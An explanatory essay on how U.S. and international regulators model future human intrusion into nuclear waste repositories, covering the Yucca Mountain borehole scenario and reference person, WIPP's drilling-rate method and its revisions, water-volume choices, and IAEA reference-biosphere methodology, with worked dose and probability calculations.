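1. The model places the hole at a random point in the repository and picks the type of package at random, in proportion to how many of each type DOE planned to bury.
2. The drill goes through the drip shield, a metal cover that keeps water off the package, and then through the package itself. The hole is about 20 centimeters wide.
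3. Water seeping down through the mountain enters the hole and dissolves some of the waste. DOE assumes that neither the shield nor the package diverts any of this water, and that the metal tubes around the spent fuel give no protection.
4. The hole soon collapses and fills with rubble, but one continuous crack runs all the way down to the water table. DOE expected the real path to be winding and broken, so the straight crack probably overstates how fast the waste moves.
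5. The contaminated water joins the aquifer and flows toward the RMEI.

Several of these choices are cautious, but the leak is small from the start. The volume of water entering the package each year is the seepage rate multiplied by the area of the hole, which is 0.0324 square meters. At a hypothetical seepage rate of 10 millimeters a year, about a third of a liter would pass through the package annually. At ten times that rate, about three liters would. The rule largely determines these volumes, without prescribing them, because it specifies a single hole of the width that water drillers use today.

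The NRC's staff reviewed the calculation, although politics interrupted the work. DOE asked to withdraw its application in March 2010, according to Volume 4 of the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014). The staff had already begun its review and published its technical analysis without regulatory conclusions. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to continue, as Power Magazine reported. In Volume 3, published in October 2014, the staff found with "reasonable expectation" that the repository meets the human intrusion limit, along with the limits for individuals and groundwater.

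This finding supports only the narrow conclusion that one borehole through a waste package and the rock above the water table, drilled after 200,000 years, would not give the RMEI more than the permitted dose. The slow release of the waste and its long journey through the aquifer are therefore enough protection when one package fails. The finding does not show that drilling into Yucca Mountain is safe, because the calculation does not cover the safety of the drillers or a hole made in the first few thousand years, when the waste is far more radioactive.

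The corrosion estimate behind the date also never went through the full licensing process. When the NRC published Volume 3, it said in an announcement reposted by beSpacific that the finding did not indicate whether the agency might authorize construction. Hearings on opponents' objections and a review by the commissioners were still required, and the NRC has never issued a license.

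## How does the WIPP rule turn past drilling into a future drilling rate?

At WIPP, DOE assigns a frequency to intrusion, which the Academy's committee advised against at Yucca Mountain. DOE counts the deep holes drilled in the surrounding region over the past 100 years and assumes that drilling will continue at the same average rate for the next 10,000 years. The committee's advice did not apply to WIPP because Congress had asked for it only for Yucca Mountain, and WIPP stayed under the EPA's general standard. The EPA published detailed criteria for WIPP in February 1996, six months after the committee's report.

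The assumed drilling rate matters a lot at WIPP because deep drilling is the only way for a significant amount of radioactive material to get out. In its 2022 notice recertifying the site, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, the EPA expects no releases if nobody drills into the repository, because the salt slowly closes around the waste.

WIPP's main test limits the total radioactivity that escapes over 10,000 years, whereas the Yucca Mountain test limits the dose to one person. The EPA scales the limit to the amount of waste in the repository and measures releases in "EPA units". DOE must show that there is at most a 1 in 10 chance of releasing more than 1 unit and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing more than 10 units. DOE needs a drilling rate because a single prescribed borehole would not produce these probabilities.

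The test also counts waste that a drill brings to the surface, which DOE may ignore at Yucca Mountain. The drill can cut out waste, gas pressure can blow pieces up the hole, or contaminated brine can rise. Brine can also escape from the hole into the Culebra, a water-bearing rock layer above the repository, and flow away underground.

### From a count of wells to a rate

*Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006), section 194.33 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the method. The numbers below come from DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024).

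1. DOE counts the deep holes that people have drilled for any resource in the Delaware Basin over the past 100 years. The basin is an oil and gas region of 23,102 square kilometers in New Mexico and Texas. A hole is deep if it would reach the repository, which now means at least 2,104 feet. In 1996 the count was 10,804.
2. DOE converts the count into a rate. Dividing 10,804 by the area and multiplying by 100, because 10,000 years contain 100 centuries, gives 46.8 holes per square kilometer per 10,000 years.
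3. The performance assessment places future holes at random in time and space. A spot above the waste is as likely a target as any other spot in the basin.
4. Future drillers use the methods that are common in the basin when DOE applies. They drill equally wide holes with the same fluids, and they seal the same share of them in the same way. Natural processes then gradually change the old holes.

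The rule also limits what DOE has to consider. It treats inadvertent drilling for resources as the most severe kind of intrusion, which leaves out anyone who comes for the waste itself. DOE need not analyze what people do with a hole after drilling it, such as injecting fluid to push out more oil, which is done at five wells near WIPP.

Section 194.32 also requires DOE to assume a 1 in 100 chance in each century that someone will mine out the minerals within the site's boundary. Over 100 centuries, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The miners are assumed not to dig into the waste, so DOE only has to work out how their mine changes the flow of water through the rock, for instance because the ground above it sinks and cracks. The EPA set the 1 in 100 figure in the rule itself, so it doesn't change with the amount of mining nearby.

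### How many holes hit the waste?

The expected number of hits is the drilling rate multiplied by the area of the waste. WIPP's original waste panels, the groups of rooms that hold the waste, cover roughly a tenth of a square kilometer. Taking exactly 0.1 keeps the arithmetic simple. At the 1996 rate, the expected number of hits over 10,000 years is:

N = 46.8 × 0.1 = 4.68

By the Poisson formula, the chance that none of them hits the waste is:

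P(no hit) = e^(−N) = e^(−4.68) ≈ 0.009

The table also shows the calculation for two other rates. One is a ceiling from EPA guidance published with the agency's general standard in 1985. Under that guidance, analysts need not assume more than 30 holes per square kilometer per 10,000 years near sedimentary rock. The other is DOE's rate for 2023.

| Rate used | Holes per km² per 10,000 years | Expected hits | Chance of no hit |
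|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 ceiling | 30 | 3.0 | 5 percent |
| 1996 | 46.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 percent |
| 2023 | 141.6 | 14.2 | About 1 in 1.4 million |

These figures ignore any early period in which guards keep drillers away. Even so, they are far from what expert teams estimated in 1991, which was a 1 to 10 percent chance of a significant intrusion at WIPP. In 1996, the rule's method already gave a more than 99 percent chance of a hit.

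A repository can pass this test even though people are almost certain to drill into it, because each hole removes very little waste. Most drillers near WIPP use a bit 12¼ inches (31 centimeters) wide for the middle section of a well. A hole of that width cuts through 0.076 square meters of waste, less than a millionth of the waste's total area. If the waste were spread evenly, 14 such holes would bring up about one part in 100,000 of it, plus whatever fell in from the sides of the holes.

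### The rate since 1996

The rate has risen every year since DOE first applied. The EPA can take years to decide on an application, so the table gives the rate in the year of each application and in the year of the decision. The dates come from the EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*.

| DOE applied | Rate that year | EPA approved | Rate that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 46.8 | 1998 | 50.3 |
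| 2004 | 54.2 | 2006 | 57.0 |
| 2009 | 61.3 | 2010 | 62.3 |
| 2014 | 77.6 | 2017 | 93.4 |
| 2019 | 105.7 | 2022 | 138.9 |

The applications themselves rely on slightly older counts. The 2004 application, for example, used 52.5, which was the rate for 2002.

The 1985 ceiling of 30 was therefore too low by the time DOE first applied, and the 2023 rate is almost five times that ceiling. If DOE had been allowed to keep using 30, its calculation would not have reflected the oil boom.

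But the official rate also lags behind the boom, because it averages over a century. Roughly two thirds of the holes in the 2023 count were not in the 1996 count. In the year to August 2023, companies completed 1,174 deep wells in the basin. At that pace, the rate would be about 508, more than three times the official figure. DOE expects the official rate to keep rising for many years, because each new year adds many more wells to the count than the year it replaces.

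Even 141.6 looks far too high as a forecast, though. Across the whole basin it implies about 3.3 million deep holes over 10,000 years, and the oil and gas will surely run out long before then. Later generations may drill for something else, as people nearly always have, but we can't tell from a count of oil wells how often they will do it. The result depends heavily on using a 100-year window, and a rate calculated from the much shorter record of how people modify AI models would also depend heavily on the window chosen.

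### A correction that lowered the rate

In its 2022 decision, the EPA objected to the way DOE handled new wells. DOE had counted wells with no recorded depth as shallow until the paperwork arrived, although most of them turned out to be deep. This delayed their effect on the rate. The EPA asked DOE to reconsider, and a supporting document revised the formula. In DOE's version it is:

rate = (K + U) × (K ÷ T) × 10,000 ÷ (23,102 × 100)

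K is the number of holes known to be deep, U is the number whose depth is unknown, and T is the total number of deep holes. The apparent aim is to count most of the holes of unknown depth as deep straight away.

DOE's figures suggest that the formula does not achieve this. DOE's total for deep holes already includes the wells waiting for paperwork, so T equals K + U, the two cancel out, and only K is left. The published rate of 141.6 is almost exactly what one gets by leaving out the 1,040 wells that were waiting for paperwork in 2023. Counting all 33,737 holes would have given 146.0. A change meant to correct an undercount therefore seems to have lowered the rate by about 3 percent. The difference is too small to affect whether WIPP complies, but it shows that regular updates alone do not keep a number accurate.

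### Did WIPP still comply?

The EPA has approved every application so far. DOE's 2019 assessment put releases at 0.069 units at a probability of 1 in 10, where the limit is 1, and at 0.75 units at a probability of 1 in 1,000, where the limit is 10. Each is below a tenth of its limit.

The calculated releases were higher than in the 2014 application, only partly because of the drilling rate. After an accident in 2014 contaminated the south end of the repository, DOE abandoned part of it and made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the empty tunnels. The EPA also found errors in the chemical data that DOE used to calculate how much plutonium and similar elements dissolve in brine. Correcting them raised the calculated release at the 1-in-1,000 point by 58 percent, to 1.19 units.

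Since 2018 the drilling rate has risen by 43 percent. If all releases had risen in proportion, the 2019 results would now be about 0.10 and 1.07 units, still far below the limits. Releases aren't simply proportional to the drilling rate, because a hole that releases brine or gas also changes the conditions for later holes.

A more recent assessment gave a similar result. DOE asked to add two waste panels, and the EPA (2025) reran the assessment with drilling data from 2024 and several less favorable assumptions about conditions underground. The higher drilling rate directly increased the amount of waste that drills cut out, and it contributed to the amount that gas pressure forced up the boreholes. Average total releases stayed below the limits, and the agency approved the panels in July 2025.

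WIPP therefore still passes by a wide margin even though the drilling rate has tripled. It passes because the salt holds the waste well and each hole removes little of it, so it would pass even if the assumed number of holes were far off. This is reassuring about the repository, but it is little evidence that the rate describes future drilling.

### Horizontal wells

The assumption that drilling methods will not change is easier to check because almost three decades have passed since the first application. In 1996 DOE reported that drillers in the Delaware Basin rarely used horizontal drilling, in which a well goes down and turns sideways through the oil-bearing rock, because it took longer and cost more. In the year to August 2023, all 29 wells completed in the nine townships around WIPP had horizontal sections. DOE cites an estimate that 95 percent of the rigs in the wider Permian Basin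 now drill this way.

The assumption failed as a prediction within 30 years of a 10,000-year period. The failure matters less for the calculation, because a horizontal well drilled through WIPP would still go more or less straight down through the waste and make one hole in it. The 29 wells reach vertical depths of 9,447 to 12,034 feet, and only the lower part of each runs sideways, far below the repository at about 2,150 feet.

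The larger effect of horizontal drilling is probably on the number of wells. It makes oil profitable to extract from rock that vertical wells cannot drain economically, which helps explain the boom. In the long run it could also protect the repository, because the horizontal sections of the 29 wells extend at least 9,200 feet, so a company could reach oil under the waste from a rig far to one side. The rule accounts for the extra wells only indirectly, through the yearly count, and its assumption of random placement ignores the possibility that drillers could go around the site.

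### The dispute over air drilling

Drillers normally pump a heavy fluid called mud down the hole to carry the broken rock back up. Some use compressed air instead, which is often faster. Critics of DOE's first application pointed out that it omitted air drilling, although companies were using the method successfully in the basin. They argued that air drilling was feasible at WIPP and could release much more radioactive material than DOE had calculated.

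The concern is physically plausible. In DOE's model, gas in the repository blows solid waste up a hole only if the gas pressure exceeds 8 megapascals, which is close to the pressure a column of drilling fluid exerts at that depth. A column of air weighs far less, so a lower gas pressure might be enough to blow waste up the hole.

DOE searched the records of 3,349 wells in the New Mexico part of the basin and found 11 in which drillers had, or might have, used air for some part of the hole. In seven, the air-drilled part went through the salt at the depth of the repository, a frequency of 0.21 percent. DOE thought this was an overestimate, because it could not confirm that drillers had used air in five of the seven. Only one possible case was near WIPP. DOE also argued that air drilling made no economic sense there, and that regulations required drillers to use saturated brine in the salt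 to protect nearby potash, a mineral used in fertilizer. In its 1998 certification, the EPA ruled that DOE did not have to consider air drilling.

DOE could not dismiss air drilling just because few drillers use it. With 4.68 expected hits, a frequency of 0.21 percent gives about a 1 in 100 chance that at least one hit is air-drilled. Counting only the two confirmed wells gives about 3 in 1,000. Both exceed the 1-in-1,000 level at which the EPA tests for large releases. These figures do not show that WIPP would fail, because an air-drilled hit would break the limit only if it released enough waste.

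The argument from local practice is better, and later evidence supports it. A second search in 1999 found five more wells with some air drilling, but none were near WIPP, and drillers had not used air to drill through the salt in any of them. DOE has found no further cases in the well records it has reviewed since. Still, the argument relies on today's potash regulations, which the rule effectively assumes will stay in place for 10,000 years.

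### Who decides what current practice is?

Assuming that current practice continues still leaves a choice about whose practice counts. In the 2019 application, DOE and the EPA disagreed about whose practice to use for plugging abandoned wells. The type of plug matters because DOE assumes that no waste escapes through a hole with a continuous cement plug through the salt.

Until 2019, DOE took its plugging data from the whole New Mexico part of the basin. That year it switched to a smaller area around the potash deposits, where regulations call for continuous plugs. The assumed share of such plugs rose from 4 to 40 percent, and calculated releases fell significantly.

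The EPA rejected the change. It found that regulators often waive the requirement where there is no potash worth mining, and DOE itself had found in 1996 that WIPP is in such a place. When the agency went back to the old method, releases rose by 16 percent at the 1-in-10 point and by 19 percent at the 1-in-1,000 point, but WIPP still passed.

In 2023 the EPA accepted a compromise, and DOE now counts plugged wells in the nine townships around the site. About 17 percent of them have a continuous plug. Yet the two agencies still disagree about whether the regulations allow exemptions, which anyone could check today. The EPA wrote in 2022 that waivers are frequent, while DOE said in its 2024 report that there is no process for granting exemptions.

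The drilling rate has caused less trouble of this kind because the rule names the Delaware Basin as the area and 100 years as the period. DOE cannot switch to an area with less drilling, although one exists. DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Annual Site Environmental Report for 2024* (2025) found that nobody started a new oil well within a mile of the site's boundary that year.

### Is it a forecast?

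Defenders of the WIPP method usually argue that the rule prescribes a calculation and was never meant as a forecast. DOE repeats the calculation with new data for each recertification. On this view, horizontal drilling did not refute the method, because the rule requires DOE to use current practice in each application, and current practice has changed.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the 1996 figures are out of date. The count is public and the formula is simple. The rate has also risen with the drilling boom, though slowly, which the fixed ceiling of 1985 could not have done.

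It is less convincing as a claim about what the number means. The EPA compares the results with limits of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 on how likely a release can be, but the calculated probabilities hold only if people keep drilling at the average rate of the past century. DOE omits this condition when it writes that its model "predicts the likelihood, frequency, and severity" of releases from future drilling. A regulator could state the condition every time, but the probability is easier to quote without it.

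Recalculation also has practical limits. In 2023 the EPA agreed to let DOE submit its next application by November 26, 2026, more than seven years after the last one. DOE keeps burying waste in the meantime, and by the end of 2024 it had filled about 45 percent of the volume the law allows. The EPA can suspend or revoke the certification if a new calculation fails, but that would not remove the waste already buried.

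Congress requires recertification only until the repository closes, so the recalculations will stop then and the last drilling rate will stand for the rest of the 10,000 years. If WIPP had closed in 1998, that rate would have been 50.3, and nobody would have had to revise it when drilling nearly tripled over the next 25 years.

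## Who is the reference person, and what landscape does that person live in?

The RMEI, whose dose determines compliance at Yucca Mountain, is an adult who lives about 18 kilometers south of the repository, above the most contaminated groundwater. This person drinks two liters of that water a day and otherwise eats and lives like the average current resident of Amargosa Valley.

The EPA's description of the reference person, section 197.21 of Title 40 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), specifies the person's location, drinking water and way of life. The NRC copied these into section 63.312 of Title 10, *Required characteristics of the reasonably maximally exposed individual*, and added two more characteristics.

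| Characteristic | What DOE must assume | Added by | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Above the highest concentration in the contaminated groundwater, outside the controlled area around the repository | EPA | High |
| Drinking water | 2 liters a day, all from local wells | EPA | High |
| Diet and living style | The mean from surveys of people in the Town of Amargosa Valley | EPA | Average |
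| Contamination of the water | The average concentration in 3,000 acre-feet a year | NRC | Average |
| Body | An adult, according to present knowledge of metabolism | NRC | Standard |

To get a dose that is high but still believable, the EPA sets one or a few of the most influential factors at their maximum and leaves the others at average. Two liters of local water a day counts as high because people also drink things that come from elsewhere. The RMEI may keep a garden but earns a living from other work. The NRC also assumes that nobody in the RMEI's community tests or treats the water.

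In 1999 the EPA proposed placing the RMEI at Lathrop Wells, a road junction about 20 kilometers from the repository where about ten people lived. It later moved the RMEI two kilometers closer because Nye County was planning to develop the land in between. Some commenters wanted the RMEI at the edge of the repository, where the contamination would be strongest. The EPA replied that the terrain there is rough and the water very deep, so a resident might pay to pump drinking water but not to irrigate a garden. It expected most of the dose to come from irrigated food, so it concluded that a person at 18 kilometers would receive more. That is true only if eating irrigated food raises the dose by more than the dilution of the water over the extra distance lowers it.

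Other commenters asked for a different reference person. The Paiute and Shoshone tribes told the EPA that they gather plants and use springs in the area. The EPA answered that the springs are probably those at Ash Meadows, about 30 kilometers from the repository, and that a deeper aquifer feeds them. Water generally flows upward out of that aquifer, so contamination is unlikely to enter it. Western Shoshone representatives asked the NRC for a reference group based on their own way of life. The NRC said it could not identify habits common to Native American groups in the region that would lead to higher exposure than the RMEI's. Both replies concern the region as it is now, so fieldwork could check whether they are right.

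### Why did the EPA reject both of the Academy's candidates?

The Academy's committee had split between a statistical group of farmers and a single subsistence farmer. The EPA rejected the subsistence farmer because neither the agency nor any commenter could show that anyone near Yucca Mountain lives that way.

The agency had more objections to the statistical group. Like Pigford, it worried that the many members living outside the contaminated area, who would receive no dose, would lower the average. Nobody had experience with the method, which was complicated and left unclear who was being protected. Most of the public comments on the Academy's report had opposed it. Using a single person placed over the contamination avoids the averaging, and the agency had used such a person in earlier regulations.

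The RMEI nevertheless shares features with each candidate. Like the subsistence farmer, the RMEI is certain to use water from the most contaminated part of the aquifer, but the diet comes from a survey of the local community, as it would for the statistical group. One commenter objected that a well is unlikely to hit the point of highest concentration, and that DOE should be allowed to count this low probability in its favor. The EPA refused, on the grounds that the RMEI is meant to test the repository, not to predict who will be exposed.

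The Academy told the EPA that the approach was "broadly consistent" with its report. The NRC, which had proposed using an average member of a farming community, said the two approaches were practically the same.

The difference from the subsistence farmer is larger and comes mostly from food. If Amargosa Valley residents grow a tenth of what they eat, the RMEI's dose from food is about a tenth of what a subsistence farmer using the same water would receive. Using the survey's diet instead of the farmer's would then lower the food dose as much as a tenfold reduction in the leak.

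### Where do 3,000 acre-feet come from?

The EPA needed to choose a volume of water for a separate test, which requires the groundwater near the site to meet federal drinking water limits. In 1999 it proposed 1,285 acre-feet a year. An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot and is about 1.23 million liters. The proposed volume would supply the households of 25 people and one average farm growing alfalfa, the crop that uses the most water in the valley. By 2001 the figure had more than doubled.

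| Use | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Two alfalfa farms of 255 acres, at 5 acre-feet per acre | 2,550 |
| A planned science museum and industrial park | 100 |
| A community of about 150 people | 120 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | 230 |
| Total | 3,000 |

The second farm is included because DOE's calculations suggested that the contamination would be roughly two kilometers wide where it crosses the boundary, and a square farm of 255 acres is only about one kilometer across. Nobody grows alfalfa at the boundary, and the real farms are 25 to 30 kilometers from the repository. The EPA counted their water at 18 kilometers to protect it before it reached them. As a check, the EPA estimated that about 2,800 to 3,700 acre-feet of the water used in the Amargosa Desert comes from the basin that includes Yucca Mountain.

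The allowance for uncertainty does not seem cautious, although the EPA called the total "cautious, but reasonable". The volume must include the most contaminated part of the aquifer, so making it larger brings in cleaner water, which lowers the average concentration and makes the test easier to pass. The second farm has the same effect. The agency did warn that very large volumes would dilute the contamination artificially.

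The NRC then used the same 3,000 acre-feet to calculate the RMEI's dose, as the EPA had suggested but not required. The NRC's own proposal had described a community of about 100 people on 15 to 25 farms and left DOE to work out how much water they would use. The NRC thought they might need anything from a few thousand to ten thousand acre-feet. The 3,000 figure is cautious compared with that range, but more lenient than the 1,285 acre-feet that the EPA had first proposed, because the larger volume dilutes the same leak to less than half the concentration.

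### How much does the volume matter?

Technetium-99 is a useful test case because it dissolves easily and travels with the groundwater. Suppose that one curie of it reaches the wells every year. A curie is 37 billion becquerels, and one becquerel (Bq) is one radioactive decay per second. The 3,000 acre-feet come to about 3.7 billion liters, so the dose from drinking water is:

concentration = 37 billion Bq ÷ 3.7 billion liters = 10 Bq per liter

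yearly intake = 10 Bq per liter × 2 liters × 365 days = 7,300 Bq

yearly dose = 7,300 Bq × 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ Sv per Bq ≈ 0.0047 mSv

The factor in the last line is the ICRP's dose coefficient for an adult who swallows technetium-99. The resulting dose is about a thirtieth of the 0.15 mSv limit. With the same repository but a tenth of the water, the concentration is 100 Bq per liter and the dose is 0.047 mSv, almost a third of the limit.

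The EPA's 1999 proposal discussed volumes from 10 to 4,000 acre-feet. The next table applies the same one-curie leak to several volumes in that range.

| Acre-feet a year | What the volume represents | Bq per liter | Yearly dose from drinking (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Estimated sustainable yield of the basin under Yucca Mountain | 7.5 | 0.0035 |
| 3,000 | The final rule | 10 | 0.0047 |
| 1,285 | The EPA's preferred volume in 1999 | 23 | 0.011 |
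| 300 | A tenth of the final volume | 100 | 0.047 |
| 120 | A community of about 150 people | 250 | 0.12 |
| 10 | Household water for 25 people | 3,000 | 1.4 |

The dose in the top row is about a fortieth of the limit, and the dose in the bottom row is nine times the limit. The volume of water therefore also determines how much the repository may leak. If drinking water were the only source of exposure, a limit of 0.15 mSv would allow a leak of about 32 curies of technetium-99 a year with 3,000 acre-feet, but only about a tenth of a curie with 10 acre-feet.

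The smallest volumes probably exaggerate the dose, because the calculation assumes that the wells catch all of the contamination, and a few household wells would miss much of it. The EPA also concluded that nobody could credibly model volumes below about 100 acre-feet. But it considered 120 acre-feet barely feasible, and the dose at that volume is still 25 times the dose at 3,000 acre-feet. Including food wouldn't reduce the difference, since the same water irrigates the crops.

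### A climate that changes around people who do not

The RMEI lives in a reference biosphere, a specified surface environment with its own water, soils, crops and ways of life. NRC's *Required characteristics of the reference biosphere* (2009), section 63.305 of Title 10, sets four conditions for it:

- The description must fit present knowledge of the region around Yucca Mountain.
- DOE must hold society, human biology, knowledge and technology constant from the day it submits its license application. The same goes for the biosphere, apart from climate.
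- DOE must vary the geology, hydrology and climate, using "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions.
- The routes by which radioactivity reaches people must be consistent with arid or semi-arid conditions.

Like the Academy's committee, the NRC treated climate differently from people because past ice ages are a guide to future ones, while there is no comparable record for human behavior. DOE wanted to remove climate from the biosphere requirements because the NRC itself did not expect climate to change people's exposure much. The NRC kept it so that the models of the surface and the rock would describe the same environment.

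The resulting landscape is slightly strange because the rainfall and groundwater flow can change while the residents keep eating the same food and pumping the same 3,000 acre-feet of water.

One commenter wanted the NRC to consider growth as well. Southern Nevada had been growing rapidly for 30 years, and people had long discussed groundwater north of Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, as a future water supply. Heavier pumping could change groundwater flow and bring the contamination closer sooner. The agency replied that such forecasts are highly uncertain in both the short and long term, and that including them would add speculation without making anyone safer.

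But the EPA had already used forecasts of growth. It relied partly on Nye County's plans and 20-year population projections to decide where the RMEI lives, and the museum, the industrial park and the 150 residents in the water budget also come from them. Using these forecasts moved the RMEI closer to the repository, which makes the test stricter, and added 220 acre-feet of water, which makes it slightly easier. Neither effect is large, but the rule does not describe the valley exactly as it was in 2001, and the agencies chose which expected changes to include.

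### The international method

Other countries can't use a desert town in Nevada as their reference, and specialists have looked for a more general approach. BIOMOVS II, an international project on modeling the biosphere, ran from 1991 to 1996 and had a working group on reference biospheres. According to IAEA's *The BIOMASS Methodology* (2025), the group found that standardized models are difficult to apply in practice because each assessment has its own site, purpose and regulations. It therefore worked on a standard procedure for building a biosphere instead of a standard biosphere.

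The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed this procedure further in a project called BIOMASS, and published the result in IAEA's *"Reference Biospheres" for solid radioactive waste disposal* (2003). The report includes worked examples, one of which is a farm whose irrigation well draws on a contaminated aquifer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Assessors state the context: what the calculation is for, what result it should give, how the radioactivity arrives, what period it covers and how cautious it should be. In the example, the radioactivity arrives through the well, and the farm is at no particular place.
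2. They choose a type of climate, terrain and human activity from standard tables, give their reasons, and decide whether the landscape will change. The farm has a temperate climate that stays the same.
3. They describe the landscape in more detail, starting with how intensively people use it. They go through lists of features, events and processes and keep the relevant ones, which for this farm include irrigation.
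4. They consider which groups of people might receive the highest doses. This means adding up what each group eats and drinks, what dust it breathes in and how much radiation it receives from its surroundings.
5. They build the model, with the help of a grid that lists the water, soil, crops and animals and shows how radioactivity moves between them. Irrigation carries it from the well to the soil, roots take it up into the crops, and cattle eat it in their fodder. The assessors then write equations for these transfers and look for data.
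6. They calculate the doses and go back to earlier steps if the results show a need.

An annex examines other assumptions about the farm, such as drinking milk from sheep instead of cows when the contaminant is iodine-129. The IAEA meant the examples partly as benchmarks for other assessments. The simplest example, a well that supplies only drinking water, is much like the technetium calculation above. Assessors must explain their choices under the procedure, but the choices are still theirs, so two teams could follow all six steps for the same site and give the farmer different diets.

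The 2025 version keeps this structure but makes two main changes, one of which is to the role of the site. Since 2003, some countries have moved from general concepts to detailed studies of real locations, and the IAEA now wants assessors to alternate between field studies and dose calculations, using each to improve the other. For example, assessors can use an elevation map to find the low points where deep groundwater is likely to surface, and refine the result with a water flow model. They then model those areas, which may be some distance from the repository.

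The other change concerns how the landscape develops over time. The 2003 report had explored this with three examples, two of them set at real places in England and Sweden, but took them only as far as the second step. With better climate models available, the IAEA now sets out four options:

- Use a biosphere that regulations prescribe. Yucca Mountain is the IAEA's example.
- Use one or more biospheres that do not change.
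- Calculate doses separately for several possible future landscapes, without putting them in order.
- Model a sequence of landscapes, or one that changes continuously.

The choice between the last two depends mainly on how long the contaminants stay in one place. If they wash out quickly, earlier landscapes hardly matter. If they build up in the mud of a lake that later dries out and becomes farmland, the order of the landscapes matters a great deal, because the farmed soil already contains the contaminants that collected in the lake.

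The IAEA has made no similar progress with people. It finds little technical basis for predicting their behavior and treats any biosphere that includes them as illustrative. Assessors typically assume past or present habits, from the site or elsewhere, and often focus on people who use local resources as much as is reasonable. This gives assessors more freedom than DOE has. They could assume a household that grows most of its own food even if no such household lives nearby today.

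The IAEA also notes that a value fixed by regulation has no uncertainty within the assessment. DOE can vary the corrosion rate from run to run, but the water volume stays at 3,000 acre-feet, so the range of doses DOE reports does not reflect uncertainty about that volume.

### Are present-day habits the least speculative choice?

The EPA admitted that the RMEI is speculative, but argued that all projections of future people are, and that a way of life people in the valley actually lead is less speculative than one nobody could find there. One commenter called it arrogant and insensitive to assume that all future people will be like us. The agency agreed that many futures are possible, but said regulators could not reach a decision if they had to consider all of them.

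This defense is convincing for the present, since a survey can establish what residents of Amargosa Valley eat now, but it is not convincing for the future. If "no change" is treated as a forecast, it is as specific as any other forecast and less likely than most.

The valley's way of life can change quickly. According to the NRC, commercial electricity arrived only in the early 1960s. Electricity made irrigation cheaper and helped bring in a dairy, a turf farm, a hotel, a casino and a golf course. A rule with the same wording written in 1955 would have described a different person.

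The present settlement pattern that DOE must use also depends partly on federal land ownership, which may not last. The NRC acknowledged that businesses other than farms could operate almost anywhere around Yucca Mountain, and that they have not done so because the federal government owns the surrounding land. The EPA's physical reasons for choosing 18 kilometers, deep water and rough ground near the mountain, would still apply if the land were sold. They are good reasons not to expect gardens there, but they don't rule out businesses such as hotels.

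Assuming that society will not change does not always make the test easier to pass. If long-distance trade in food collapsed, people who grew their own could receive much higher doses than the RMEI. People would receive lower doses if they tested their water and stopped drinking it. Nobody knows which kind of change is more likely, so nobody can say whether the assumption is cautious overall.

A better defense is that present-day habits are easy to check and hard for the applicant to manipulate. That justifies using one present-day person to decide whether the repository passes, but not leaving other people out of the analysis. One commenter suggested calculating the dose to a subsistence farmer less than 20 kilometers away, only to learn how much the result depends on habits. The NRC declined because it thought the results of such an unrealistic scenario would be hard to relate to the conditions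 it anticipated.

That is a weak reason, since the same document says its assumptions about the RMEI's community are most likely not an accurate prediction either. The extra calculation would have left the compliance test unchanged and shown how much of the repository's safety margin depends on people in Amargosa Valley continuing to buy most of their food elsewhere.

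## How much do other countries' conventions differ?

Regulators in different countries broadly agree to assume that a future intruder does not know about the waste and uses today's technology, but they disagree about what a bad result means for the license. This suggests that evidence alone does not determine the rule. If it did, regulators working separately would end up with much the same one, just as laboratories that separately measure the half-life of plutonium-239 all get about 24,000 years.

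Suppose an applicant calculates that a borehole through a canister would give people living nearby 5 mSv a year. The repository would fail Yucca Mountain's standard but meet South Korea's, which limits the dose from an intrusion scenario to 10 mSv a year. In Sweden, the applicant would report the dose but leave it out of the total risk used to judge compliance.

*Recommendations on Postclosure Aspects of Generic Standards for the Permanent Disposal* (Kessler, Swift and colleagues, 2023) compares such rules for a committee of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favors nuclear power. It draws on a US review board's survey of 13 countries and on guidance from international organizations.

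### Intrusion as a test of the design

In a passage of Publication 81 (1998) that Kessler and colleagues quote, the ICRP recommends studying the consequences of one or more plausible stylized intrusions to see how resilient the repository is. It advises against including the probability of intrusion in the calculation that regulators compare with a limit, because there is no scientific basis for predicting human actions. The Academy's committee had reached the same conclusion three years earlier. The ICRP's later Publication 122 organizes its advice by how much oversight of the site remains, and inadvertent intrusion becomes a concern once that oversight has lapsed.

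The Nuclear Energy Agency, through which OECD countries cooperate on nuclear matters, had two working groups on future human actions. One dealt with how to assess them and the other with how to regulate them, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Elements of a regulatory strategy for the consideration of future human actions*.

*SSG-29 Near Surface Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* repeats the IAEA's general numerical criteria for disposal. The calculated dose from waste released by natural processes should stay below 0.3 mSv a year. For intrusion, the criteria depend on the yearly dose to people living around the site. Below 1 mSv, the developer need not do anything more. Between 1 and 20 mSv, the developer should make reasonable efforts to reduce the chance of intrusion or its consequences. Above 20 mSv, the developer should consider another way to dispose of the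 waste. An intrusion dose of 5 mSv would therefore call for work on the design under the IAEA criteria, but would be grounds for refusing a license at Yucca Mountain.

In 2013 the IAEA started the HIDRA project (Human Intrusion in the Context of Disposal of Radioactive Waste) to develop this use of intrusion scenarios. More than 20 countries took part, with working groups on topics such as societal factors and stylized scenarios. The project looked at how intrusion should affect decisions throughout the life of a disposal site, including where to put it and how to build it. *Considerations Related to Human Intrusion in the Context of Disposal* (Seitz, Kumano and colleagues, 2014) traces the problem to the preferred method of disposal, because burying waste in one place keeps it away from people but also creates a concentrated source that someone could later disturb.

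Assumptions about people's habits matter less for comparing two designs than for testing whether a design meets a fixed dose limit. If one design releases half as much as another through the same borehole, with the same mixture of radioactive elements at the same time, it gives half the dose whether people drink two liters of the water a day or four. But how much they drink can determine whether the dose is within the limit.

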